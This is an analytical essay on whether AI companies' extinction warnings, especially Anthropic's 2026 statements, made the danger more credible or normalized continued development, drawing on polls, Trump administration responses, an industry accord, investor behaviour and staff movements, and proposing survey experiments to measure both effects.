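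### Surveys of officials

The share of local US elected officials who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures from surveys that put the same questions to 524 officials from counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. With samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 6 points.

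Most of the increase in support came from Republicans. Their support rose from 43% to 68%, while Democrats' rose from 75% to 84%, narrowing the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. The share expecting a positive effect fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35% to 55%.

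Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit the release of ChatGPT for the wider surge in regulation, and say they cannot rule out other influences. The companies' warnings are one possible influence, but their timing makes them unlikely to explain most of the change. The second wave ran in May and June 2023. Altman testified in mid-May and the extinction statement appeared on 30 May, so some officials had probably answered before either. Comparing answers from before and after the statement would test its effect, but with about 250 people in each group, support would have to shift by about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance.

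These officials also mostly expected dangers other than those in the extinction statement. Of those surveyed, 83% foresaw more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, and 59% more political polarization. Democrats and Republicans held similar views about most of AI's risks and benefits but differed more over policy.

Local officials do not regulate frontier developers. Only 30% thought they were likely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so. No published survey appears to have measured the views of members of Congress or their staff on catastrophic AI risk before and after a company's warning. Repeating the 2023 questions in 2026 would at least show whether Republican officials kept their new support for regulation after Trump opposed it.

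In an experiment before ChatGPT came out, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Legislators were more likely to follow up when the email contained a story about a person or expert information than when it only introduced the organization, and stories and expert information worked about equally well. Following up doesn't mean a legislator was persuaded, and none of the emails came from an AI company. But the result fits the summer focus groups, which responded better to the story of the Hugging Face attack than to the executives' authority.

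### Counting bills and speeches

Researchers can also study what legislators write and say, which avoids the problem of unanswered surveys. The simplest method is to count bills. Hatz and colleagues cite figures showing that AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14.

Those totals measure attention to AI of every kind. Many of the state laws dealt with police use of AI, privacy, pornography or faked political advertisements. The totals would also have risen if legislators had tried ChatGPT but never heard that AI might cause human extinction. To measure the influence of the companies' warnings, a researcher would have to search speeches and reports for specific claims, such as loss of control or AI-designed weapons, and record whom each speaker credits. No published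 analysis of congressional speech appears to have done this for the whole period since 2023.

Legislators' public mentions of Anthropic can understate or overstate its influence on them. A legislator who privately relied on an Anthropic briefing might publicly credit a university scientist instead, because voters distrust AI executives. A legislator who opposes Anthropic may mention its warnings repeatedly to ridicule them.

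### "Things that won't happen"

The American government's response in the autumn of 2026 is easier to trace because President Trump says so much in public. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) covered Amodei's September essay in The American Conservative on the afternoon it appeared, along with Musk's comment that "Dario is right" and Altman's promise to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI as well. Trump's first known reply came the next day, 13 September, when a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation.

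In September, Trump answered, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). But he also said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump had therefore already accepted the idea of guardrails eight weeks before he made news for doing so in a television interview.

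The next day Trump was much harsher. AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) quotes his post that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic and listed it as a hoax alongside climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. That afternoon he called a technology conference while Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, was on stage, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

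The essay is the best explanation for these statements. The first was a response to a reporter's question about slowing down, and the second included an attack on industry leaders who want regulation. The posts that AP and Basu quote don't mention the Hugging Face attack, which had happened in July. But Trump was hearing other warnings besides Amodei's. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before, and Basu describes earlier warnings spreading so widely on social media that David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested they were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

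Trump's immediate response to the warning was to dismiss the danger publicly, whatever he privately believes. He had long opposed regulating AI and might have said much the same at another time, but he probably would not have spent that Monday telling the country that AI takeover was a hoax if the heads of three leading companies had not treated it as a serious risk over the weekend.

Trump thought the executives were asking for regulation that would hurt their own companies, but this did not make him believe them. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and took the request as a sign of poor business sense. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture assumes instead that regulation would benefit the companies, so the two objections cannot both be right about the same rules. Since the two men opposed regulation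 for contradictory reasons, their opposition probably came before the reasons.

Trump also distrusted Anthropic already, so a warning from the company was unlikely to persuade him. AP notes that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. In the same series of posts, Trump said his administration had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Musk and Altman had repeated the warning, but their support did not help.

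### Legislators and candidates

Some Democrats responded in the opposite way. Two days after the "hoax" posts, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland calling on the country to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place". He wanted mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. His proposal goes beyond Amodei's September request in one respect, because the slowdown would last until the rules exist. Van Hollen's statement came after the essay, but also after Trump had told voters that Democrats were behind the scare, which gave him a political reason to respond as a Democratic senator.

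Republican candidates had electoral reasons, independent of Amodei's warnings, to keep their distance from the president. On 18 September, ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) described a split between them over AI and data centers. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, cited a poll that week in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centers.

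The warnings could still have influenced candidates indirectly, by changing what voters believed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, cite a poll in which 60% of the electorate, and 65% of swing voters, thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". This gives politicians some reason to side with the executives, whether or not they accept the argument. But measured fear of extinction had barely changed between 2023 and the spring of 2026, and the issue on which candidates were visibly breaking with Trump was data centers. This indirect influence therefore explains less of the candidates' behavior than the polls might suggest.

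### The accord and the task force

Trump did not change his position right away. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that this was China's position too. At the White House, Xi then called for AI safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). His call weakened the argument against safeguards that China would never want them. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, pointed to the contrast.

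Five days later Trump signed an accord with the industry. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Huang. The companies agreed to have "robust internal controls", let an independent auditor check whether they work, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

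The outside auditors may not be a result of Amodei's essay, even though it had promised outside evaluators at Anthropic 17 days earlier and Altman had then made a similar promise. Altman had already asked Congress for independent audits in 2023, and in July of that year leading AI companies had agreed with President Biden to let outsiders test their models. Any agreement between AI companies and a president might include outside checks. The new and distinctive part of Amodei's request was to slow development, and none of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe would do that.

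Trump therefore accepted part of the companies' remedy but not their reason for it. At the meeting he praised AI for the "unbelievable growth" it would bring, while Amodei told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Neither man's public remarks indicate that Amodei persuaded the president of anything in private that day.

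Politics explains the accord better than persuasion does. Rugaber and colleagues write that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose party was about to defend its seats, also took part. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that Trump's approval rating had fallen to record lows. A voluntary agreement would let him show voters that he was doing something without imposing rules he disliked. Basu also reports that Trump dismissed the idea that data centers would make Republicans lose the election, which is some evidence against this explanation. But he may have said that to reassure voters and investors, or Johnson and others may have been worried even if he wasn't.

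The essay probably did affect the timing. Without it, the heads of the companies would have had less reason to ask for rules in September, and the White House would have had less reason to gather them in one room. A warning can influence the agenda even when the person setting that agenda thinks the warning is nonsense.

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This was mostly a consequence of the accord, since Trump had said on 29 September that he would soon name someone to oversee it. The idea was older than the companies' White House meeting, since Stan's headline had referred to an "AI Force" on 20 September. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer,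 and answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

Its stated purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which Trump said many people consider bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He seems to accept the companies' claims about AI's power but reject their claims about its danger. Warnings like Amodei's contain both, and the claims about power can make a president more eager to build AI. But Trump could have got his view of AI's power from Huang or the stock market, so Anthropic may bear very little responsibility for it.

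Closer attention from the White House could also make federal testing less independent. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is a Commerce Department division that works on AI safety. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The request might mean that the president's staff had begun to take test results seriously, or that they wanted to control them.

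### After the midterms

Trump was more conciliatory after the elections. The law firm WilmerHale wrote that the results amounted to what many had called a "blue tidal wave" of Democratic gains. Trump discussed the Republican losses and AI in an interview broadcast on 8 November (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

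The midterms best explain his offer to Democrats, whose votes he would need to pass any law in the new Congress. They explain the word "guardrails" less well, because he had already used it in Ireland. His description of the danger had changed, though. In September he said the warnings concerned "things that won't happen", but in November he called the risks "manageable", which implies that they exist. Eight weeks of argument, including a meeting with Amodei, may have had some effect on him. But the interviewer had asked whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, and someone who had not changed his mind could easily have answered that the risks were manageable.

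Within two weeks he was again talking as he had in September. At a summit of Pacific leaders on 19 November, he warned against robust regulations that would "stifle" the industry (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). Xi again called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The difference between Trump's two statements is due to his audience, not to any poll, election or new essay that came between them. In the interview he was talking to American voters after a defeat, and at the summit he was talking to foreign governments that might want a say over American companies.

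Trump's view of policy may hardly have changed all autumn. He may have been willing throughout to accept light or voluntary safeguards, but not anything that might slow American companies. This would fit the remark in Ireland, the accord, the interview and the summit speech. The only exception would be the "hoax" posts, which would then have been an outburst. If so, neither the essays nor the midterms changed his view much in November.

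A few days before the summit, the United States had also moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. Amodei has long wanted tighter controls of this kind, and at the Council on Foreign Relations he had called them "quite essential". The administration took this step even though it rejected his warnings. Rivalry with China is enough to explain the move, and officials could support it without thinking AI any more dangerous than other strategic technologies.

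Congress may soon become a more important audience than the president. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders bracing for a Democratic Congress before the 2026 midterms. After the election, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told companies to expect more congressional oversight and to prepare for inquiries early in the new term. It also advised them to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Lawyers give this advice because a committee can ask an executive under oath why the company said one thing and did another. If that happens often, public warnings will become riskier for insincere companies, and lawmakers will have better grounds for believing the warnings they hear.

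On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reports that the companies have until the end of the month to hire their outside auditors. The agreement came three days after Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new warnings, but the task force exists to oversee the accord and would have had to set dates eventually. The accord is not binding, so the administration cannot use it to force companies to meet the deadlines.

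## Signs of whether continued building has become accepted

Six days after Amodei's September essay, CBS News reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents had some hopes, notably for scientific advances, but were more pessimistic than optimistic.

People who think AI may turn on humans but don't want its developers to stop have, to some degree, accepted continued building. A normalization effect would produce this combination of views, but so would ordinary weighing of benefits and risks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In it, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and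 64% called the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways a good reason not to. At least 47% therefore gave both answers. Someone who held both views could favor slow development without being influenced by Anthropic.

Hopes for medicine seem a likelier source of people's reluctance to stop building AI than any argument about a race, such as the belief that China would build it anyway. If that belief were the reason, people should care a lot about competing with China, but they care less about it than about most other goals. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported from the same poll that about half put a high importance on promoting innovation, and slightly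 fewer on competing with China. Still, 60% in the Bryson Gillette survey called competition a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

People also wanted AI to slow down long before Amodei asked for it. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a list compiled by an advocacy group, includes a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development. Amodei later said he had seen little use in a pause at that time. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February 2026, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so small differences between the results are not meaningful, but roughly two-thirds of Americans have wanted a slower pace for three years. Most of the public already held the view in Amodei's essay,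 so public agreement with it is poor evidence that it persuaded anyone.

Some of the largest majorities for caution come from questions that assumed building would continue. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% favoured rapid advance. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) similarly reported that eight in ten voters favoured careful development, while two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Someone who thinks nobody should build advanced AI would have had to choose the careful option in both polls, and so would Amodei.

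### Is it wrong to create AI?

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that addressed permissibility more directly. Between 7 and 16 October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 2,519 adults whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits. About half (49.5%) disagreed, 26.5% agreed and 24% took neither side.

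Another statement, close to Amodei's own argument, was that it would be irresponsible not to create AI given its potential benefits. The public split almost evenly, with 35.6% agreeing and 33.8% disagreeing, a gap that chance could easily produce. Fewer people (26.7%) agreed with a stronger statement, that humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI, and 43.8% disagreed. More people seem to think building AI is permissible than think it is a duty.

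Some people who accept the creation of AI are still uneasy about its use. In the same survey, 59.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should never be crossed". Since 49.5% denied that creating AI is wrong, at least 9% of the sample held both opinions. They may have interpreted "boundaries" loosely, or they may blame people who misuse AI rather than those who make it.

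These answers are about AI in general, which Eom and colleagues described to respondents beforehand with examples such as self-driving cars, photo applications that recognize faces, and recommendations for films and music. A quarter of respondents thought it wrong to create even this kind of AI. But someone who sees no harm in film recommendations may still firmly oppose a machine that can outwit every human institution, and the Wisconsin survey would count that person as accepting AI.

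An earlier survey from the same university allows a rough comparison over time. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 2,700 adults in February and March 2020, before Anthropic existed. They asked whether creating AI is morally acceptable, not whether it is wrong, and both surveys included questions about support for research.

| Statement | Survey | Accepting answer | Neither | Objecting answer | Accepting per objecting |
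|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is morally acceptable | 2020 | 38.3% | 41.9% | 19.9% | 1.9 |
| It is wrong to create AI, regardless of benefits | 2025 | 49.5% | 24.0% | 26.5% | 1.9 |
| I support research on AI | 2020 | 53.3% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 3.1 |
| I support research that involves AI | 2025 | 61.2% | 19.4% | 19.5% | 3.1 |

Support for research rose by about 8 points, well beyond what chance would explain in samples this large. But opposition rose too, and the ratio of supporters to opponents hardly changed, so the rise in support alone doesn't show that AI had become more acceptable. The neutral group shrank, and the people who left it seem to have split between support and opposition in about the same proportions as those who already had a view. The two moral questions show the same pattern, although their wording differs so much that the identical ratios are partly luck. People tend to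 agree with statements pollsters put to them, which would inflate acceptance in the 2020 question and objection in the 2025 one. Acceptance may therefore have risen a little more than the table suggests.

Over the same period, acceptance did not fall, even though people came to see AI as much riskier. In 2020, Calice and colleagues found that 32.8% expected AI to be mostly or very risky for democratic society. In 2025, 48.6% chose one of the two highest ratings for risk to society.

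A credibility effect and a normalization effect would together create that pattern. The same pattern would appear if people had simply come to see AI as both more dangerous and more useful, and the share who expected AI to be mostly or very beneficial did rise from 18.7% to 25.5%. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and using it could convince people that AI is powerful and useful without their reading any essay. The comparison is also weakened because different firms collected the answers, the definitions of AI differed, and "democratic society" may have led people in 2020 to think about elections. The second survey predates all the warnings of 2026, so it cannot show whether Amodei's recent essays made building seem more or less acceptable.

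### Expecting what one would forbid

The Bryson Gillette survey, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025, asked separately whether people expected advanced AI and whether they would permit it. It described "expert-level" AI as able to pursue complex goals by itself and match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI as far exceeding the best humans at nearly all mental work.

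Three-quarters of respondents thought somebody would develop expert-level AI, and 67% thought somebody would develop superhuman AI. Only 23% expected technical limits or government to prevent superhuman AI. Yet 64% said either that nobody should ever develop it (30%) or that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. Just 16% were content for development to go ahead through normal business or as quickly as possible.

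At least 31% of Americans both expected superhuman AI and objected to building it under current conditions, by the same arithmetic used earlier for distrust and fear. The minimum is also 31% for expert-level AI. These people are resigned to AI but do not approve of it, and a pollster who asked only whether AI is coming would mistake them for supporters.

In October 2025, three months before Amodei called stopping superhuman AI "untenable", most people in the survey already thought it was coming. His January essay therefore cannot have given them the idea, though earlier remarks by several companies might have. The questionnaire may also have contributed. Respondents read that Meta and OpenAI had stated their intention to build superhuman AI, and that Google, Anthropic and others were working on expert-level AI, which strongly hints that somebody will succeed. They also saw a list of risks,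 including human extinction, before being asked what they would permit. The Future of Life Institute wants tighter control of AI, so it had reason to welcome a large number of objectors. The overlap would remain even with a fair amount of bias in either direction, but the exact percentages might change.

Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on how well they could judge what current AI systems can do, such as deceiving people. Among high scorers, 77% expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to call possible extinction a good reason not to build it (79% against 48%). If they learned about AI partly from the companies, these results would fit a credibility effect and a belief that superhuman AI is inevitable, but they show no sign of approval for building it. Education also explains part of the pattern, because college graduates were more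 likely than others to expect advanced AI.

People may hold their stated limits on AI development less firmly than their survey answers suggest. Just under two-thirds of the sample supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many must have supported both. AI and machine-learning workers were the group most in favour of unrestricted development, at 52%, yet even more of them supported heavily regulated development. Some of them therefore endorsed two contradictory policies, probably because each sounded reasonable when they read it. CBS found that the public does not want to stop, while this survey found majority support for a halt of uncertain length. Both findings can be true if people have not had to choose between stopping and continuing.

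### Trust and daily use

General trust in how businesses use AI has changed too little, and too unevenly, to show growing acceptance. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year before but slightly above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The earlier rise could mean that people were starting to accept continued building, and the later dip that this acceptance didn't last. Both changes could also have come from people's experience with chatbots at work.

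Politics has a clearer effect. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) compared confidence that AI will act in the public interest in late 2024 and August 2026. The national figure barely moved from 46%, but Democrats fell from 56% to 44% while Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. A company's messaging is unlikely to have caused this reversal. The change from a Democratic president to a Republican who promotes AI is a much more likely cause. Even so, 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, so their increased confidence doesn't mean they want to leave the companies alone.

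People can use AI without consenting to it, just as drivers buy petrol while worrying about the climate. An office worker, for example, may use Claude because the employer pays for it and expects results. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly, while 58% trusted it little or not at all. Rutgers University reported that 48% of daily users were worried about AI. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30% of those who objected to expert-level AI had never used AI tools, so most of the objectors had used them.

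Differences between countries hint that prominent warnings do not by themselves make the public more accepting. Axios cites a 2025 Stanford report in which more than 80% of people in China had optimistic views of AI, compared with 39% of Americans. Most of the companies that issue extinction warnings are American, so their home public is the less optimistic one. But the countries also differ in economic growth, press freedom and many other ways, and the report found more trust in developing countries generally. The gap would probably exist even without Amodei's warnings.

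### What the news takes for granted

News coverage could make building AI seem normal without anyone arguing that it is. If most stories about AI are about new products, readers will come to think of frontier models as something companies release every few months, like phones.

The best-known evidence of companies' influence over AI coverage predates the period that matters here. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. About 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk, who was already warning that AI could threaten humanity. Companies therefore already had great influence over AI coverage before Anthropic existed and four years before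 ChatGPT was released.

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied 30 years of New York Times articles. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worry about losing control of AI grew toward the end of that period. If such stories became more common after 2023, a researcher could not attribute the whole rise to AI companies, because the trend began earlier.

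Governments were describing AI as unavoidable at about the same time. Bareis and Katzenbach's *Talking AI into Being* (2022) compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, though they had different hopes for it. These were policy documents, not news stories, but journalists report on such documents. The officials who wrote in these terms did not need to learn them from Amodei.

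None of the three studies measures what share of recent coverage follows company announcements or describes AI as a race, but individual stories from September 2026 show how a company's warning becomes news. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, an analysis for TheWrap, Cheng (2026) opened by asking whether the major AI companies had "finally come to their senses". The story reported a company's announcement and listed Amodei's three proposals near the top. Coverage also followed industry announcements in the past, but in this one the industry said it should go slower.

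The Associated Press article on the October poll shows how the executives' authority can influence readers secondhand. Ortutay and Sanders described loss of control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern, and noted that even the leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown. They then cited China as Trump's reason for refusing. A reader would learn that the danger is serious enough to alarm the people building AI, and that a race is under way. The builders' alarm supports a credibility effect. The race could make building seem unavoidable, but that point came from the president, and the reporters would have had to include it whatever Anthropic thought.

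### Investors

The large sums investors have given Anthropic are a very concrete sign of acceptance. The company raised $30 billion in February 2026, a few weeks after Amodei published an essay on how AI might go catastrophically wrong, and the essay evidently did not deter these investors.

Anthropic's revenue growth can account for its higher valuation. In September 2025, the company raised money at a valuation of $183 billion, having announced annualized revenue of just over $5 billion. In February 2026, it announced annualized revenue of $14 billion and raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Its valuation had roughly doubled while its revenue had almost tripled, so investors paid about $27 per dollar of annualized revenue, down from about $36. Investors could have accepted the February valuation because of this growth alone, without considering catastrophic risk, and these figures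 show no clear effect from the company's warnings.

There is also no good example of a comparable company that kept quiet about AI risk. Investors have put vast amounts into OpenAI and xAI too, but the leaders of both have given warnings. Meta is a poor comparison because it can pay for AI out of its advertising profits.

Some executives ask people to accept the risk and give investors a reason to do so. Axios quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, arguing that without support for the military it would be hard to explain to Americans why they are "absorbing the risk of disrupting the very fabric of our society". Karp was talking about social upheaval, not extinction, but he admits a danger and offers national security as the reason to go ahead, which is the kind of argument normalization requires. Investors who now regard risky building as justified may therefore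 have got that idea from someone other than Anthropic.

The stock market's reaction to the September essay is a poor measure of what investors thought of it. Anthropic was not yet listed, so traders could respond only by buying or selling shares in other companies, such as the chip maker Nvidia, or Amazon and Google, which own stakes in Anthropic. Amodei also published the essay on a Saturday, and by the time American markets opened on Monday, traders had the responses of Altman, Musk and Trump to consider as well.

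Even a market reaction to the essay alone would be hard to interpret. If Nvidia's shares had dropped sharply, the natural explanation would be that traders expected the companies to slow down and buy fewer chips, which they could expect without believing in the danger. No drop might mean that traders thought the danger was nonsense, or that they took it seriously but doubted that anyone would slow down.

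Anthropic's listing in November is somewhat better evidence, because buyers knew that its chief executive had asked the industry to slow down and had promised to stop if safety proved impossible. They evidently thought he was unlikely to have to stop soon, or that they could sell before he did. But shareholders can disapprove of a company and still expect to profit from it, and many others own shares only because a fund manager chose them.

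### Who joins and who leaves

AI researchers are a small group, but the jobs they take may influence what other elites think acceptable.

Anthropic has been good at attracting and keeping such people. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It also found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Google DeepMind's leaders have said much less about catastrophe than Anthropic's, so its similar rate counts against attributing high retention to the warnings.

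The flow of staff from OpenAI to Anthropic has other explanations too. Engineers like to join fast-growing companies, and Anthropic's shares were gaining value quickly. Claude was already popular with programmers. Amodei says that some recruits come because of Anthropic's responsible practices. He is in a position to know, but candidates who want a job have a reason to tell him this even if it isn't true.

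Safety clearly mattered in Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic. He led OpenAI's work on keeping superhuman AI under control until May 2024, when he resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within the month. If no frontier developer had had a reputation for caution, he might have gone to a university or a nonprofit and become a critic of the whole industry. In that case, Anthropic's reputation turned a potential opponent into a builder. But he might also have stayed at OpenAI and argued from inside, in which case Anthropic's reputation only moved a builder from one company to another, perhaps to one where he could do more good.

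This sort of recruitment could strongly affect what researchers consider acceptable, even if the public never notices. A company that talks openly about extinction will appeal most to people who worry about it, who are also the people most likely to object to building AI. Once hired, they have colleagues they respect, shares in the company and a daily reason to think the work is justified. Hubinger's decision to stay at Anthropic despite his fears is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with a belief that he can reduce the danger more from inside.

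Resignations suggest that some employees have not accepted continued building, but they are rare and easy to read too much into. Coxon's departure suggests that a company's warnings can lead its own staff to leave, because an employee who takes them seriously may decide that the work is wrong. But a public resignation attracts more attention than many quiet decisions to stay. Coxon's reasons also concerned the companies' conduct, which he could observe for himself, so he might have left even a company that never mentioned extinction.

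The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fall between Hubinger and Coxon, since the statement did not ask them to stop working on the technology they wanted to be able to slow. Like the third of the public who expect superhuman AI and object to how companies are building it, they did not think everything was fine. Unlike the public, each of them could have refused to take part. Most probably thought refusing was pointless because of competition between companies, an argument they drew from their own experience as well as from their employers.

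## How the two effects could be measured

If fear of AI has grown since Anthropic began issuing warnings, Anthropic caused only part of the growth. Suppose 45% of Americans fear an AI catastrophe today, up from 35% a few years ago. Scientists, rival executives and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face would have frightened some people even if Anthropic had issued no warnings. If 43% would be afraid in that case, Anthropic's credibility effect is 2 of the 10 points.

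The normalization effect is measured separately. If 50% of Americans now think it is acceptable to build superhuman AI, and 47% would have thought so if Anthropic had kept quiet, the effect is 3 percentage points.

In statistics, a study's *estimand* is the quantity it is designed to estimate. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) treats defining the estimand as the first step, and gives the example of a new school curriculum. A researcher might want to know how the curriculum affected the students in the experiment, or how it would affect similar students elsewhere. A researcher studying Anthropic's warnings has to choose whether to measure the beliefs of voters or congressional aides, and whether to measure them a day or a year after a warning.

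### What Anthropic might have done instead

The researcher also has to specify what Anthropic does in the imagined world. If it trains the same models but gives no public warnings, the comparison with the real world isolates the effect of the warnings. If its leaders call for every developer to shut down, the comparison tests the effect of a different message. If Anthropic stops building models, its products disappear along with its reasons for defending them, so the comparison measures the effect of the company's whole strategy, not just its messaging.

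If Amodei had published nothing in September 2026, other people would also have behaved differently. Altman and Musk would have had no call from him to support, and Trump might not have spent the following Monday calling AI takeover a hoax. A full estimate of the warning's effect includes these reactions. An experiment in which people read an essay alone leaves them out, so it could find that a warning persuades readers even if the public argument that followed the real warning cancelled the effect.

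### An experiment that varies the speaker and the speaker's conduct

The best model comes from climate change research. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk in which a leading climate researcher urges the audience to save energy and recommends a policy such as a carbon tax. Someone then asks how much energy he uses at home. In one version he has a modest house and a low energy bill, and in the other he has a large house and a high bill, and has not bought efficient appliances.

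Participants rated the frugal researcher's credibility at 0.51 and the wasteful one's at 0.07, on a scale from -1 to 1. The effect on support for policies was much smaller. Support for most of the policies was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the wasteful researcher recommended them. In a second study, with 1,772 people, a researcher who had cut his energy use was about as credible as one who had always been frugal.

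A similar result for AI would suggest that a company could recover its credibility by stopping development. But the comparison is imperfect, because a scientist's heating bill is little evidence of whether the planet is warming, while an AI company's decision to keep building may be evidence that insiders think the danger is tolerable. The main result of an experiment on AI would be whether the company's conduct changed participants' beliefs about the risk. Attari and colleagues did not report whether the researcher's conduct changed participants' beliefs about climate change, and used those beliefs to help explain their other answers.

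Everyone in the four main groups would read the same warning about AI. Half would read that it came from the chief executive of a leading AI company, and half that it came from a university scientist with no stake in any such company. In the question period, half of each speaker's readers would learn that the speaker is still working on a more powerful system or, for the scientist, on research that makes AI more capable. The other half would learn that the speaker stopped this work a year ago because of the danger.

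A fifth group would read about the executive's company and its plans for a more powerful system, but no warning. The effect of the warning is the difference in beliefs between this group and the people who read the warning from an executive who keeps building. A comparison with people who had read nothing would mix that effect with the effect of learning what the company was building. A sixth group could read the executive's call for governments to shut down every developer, to test whether different words would be more persuasive.

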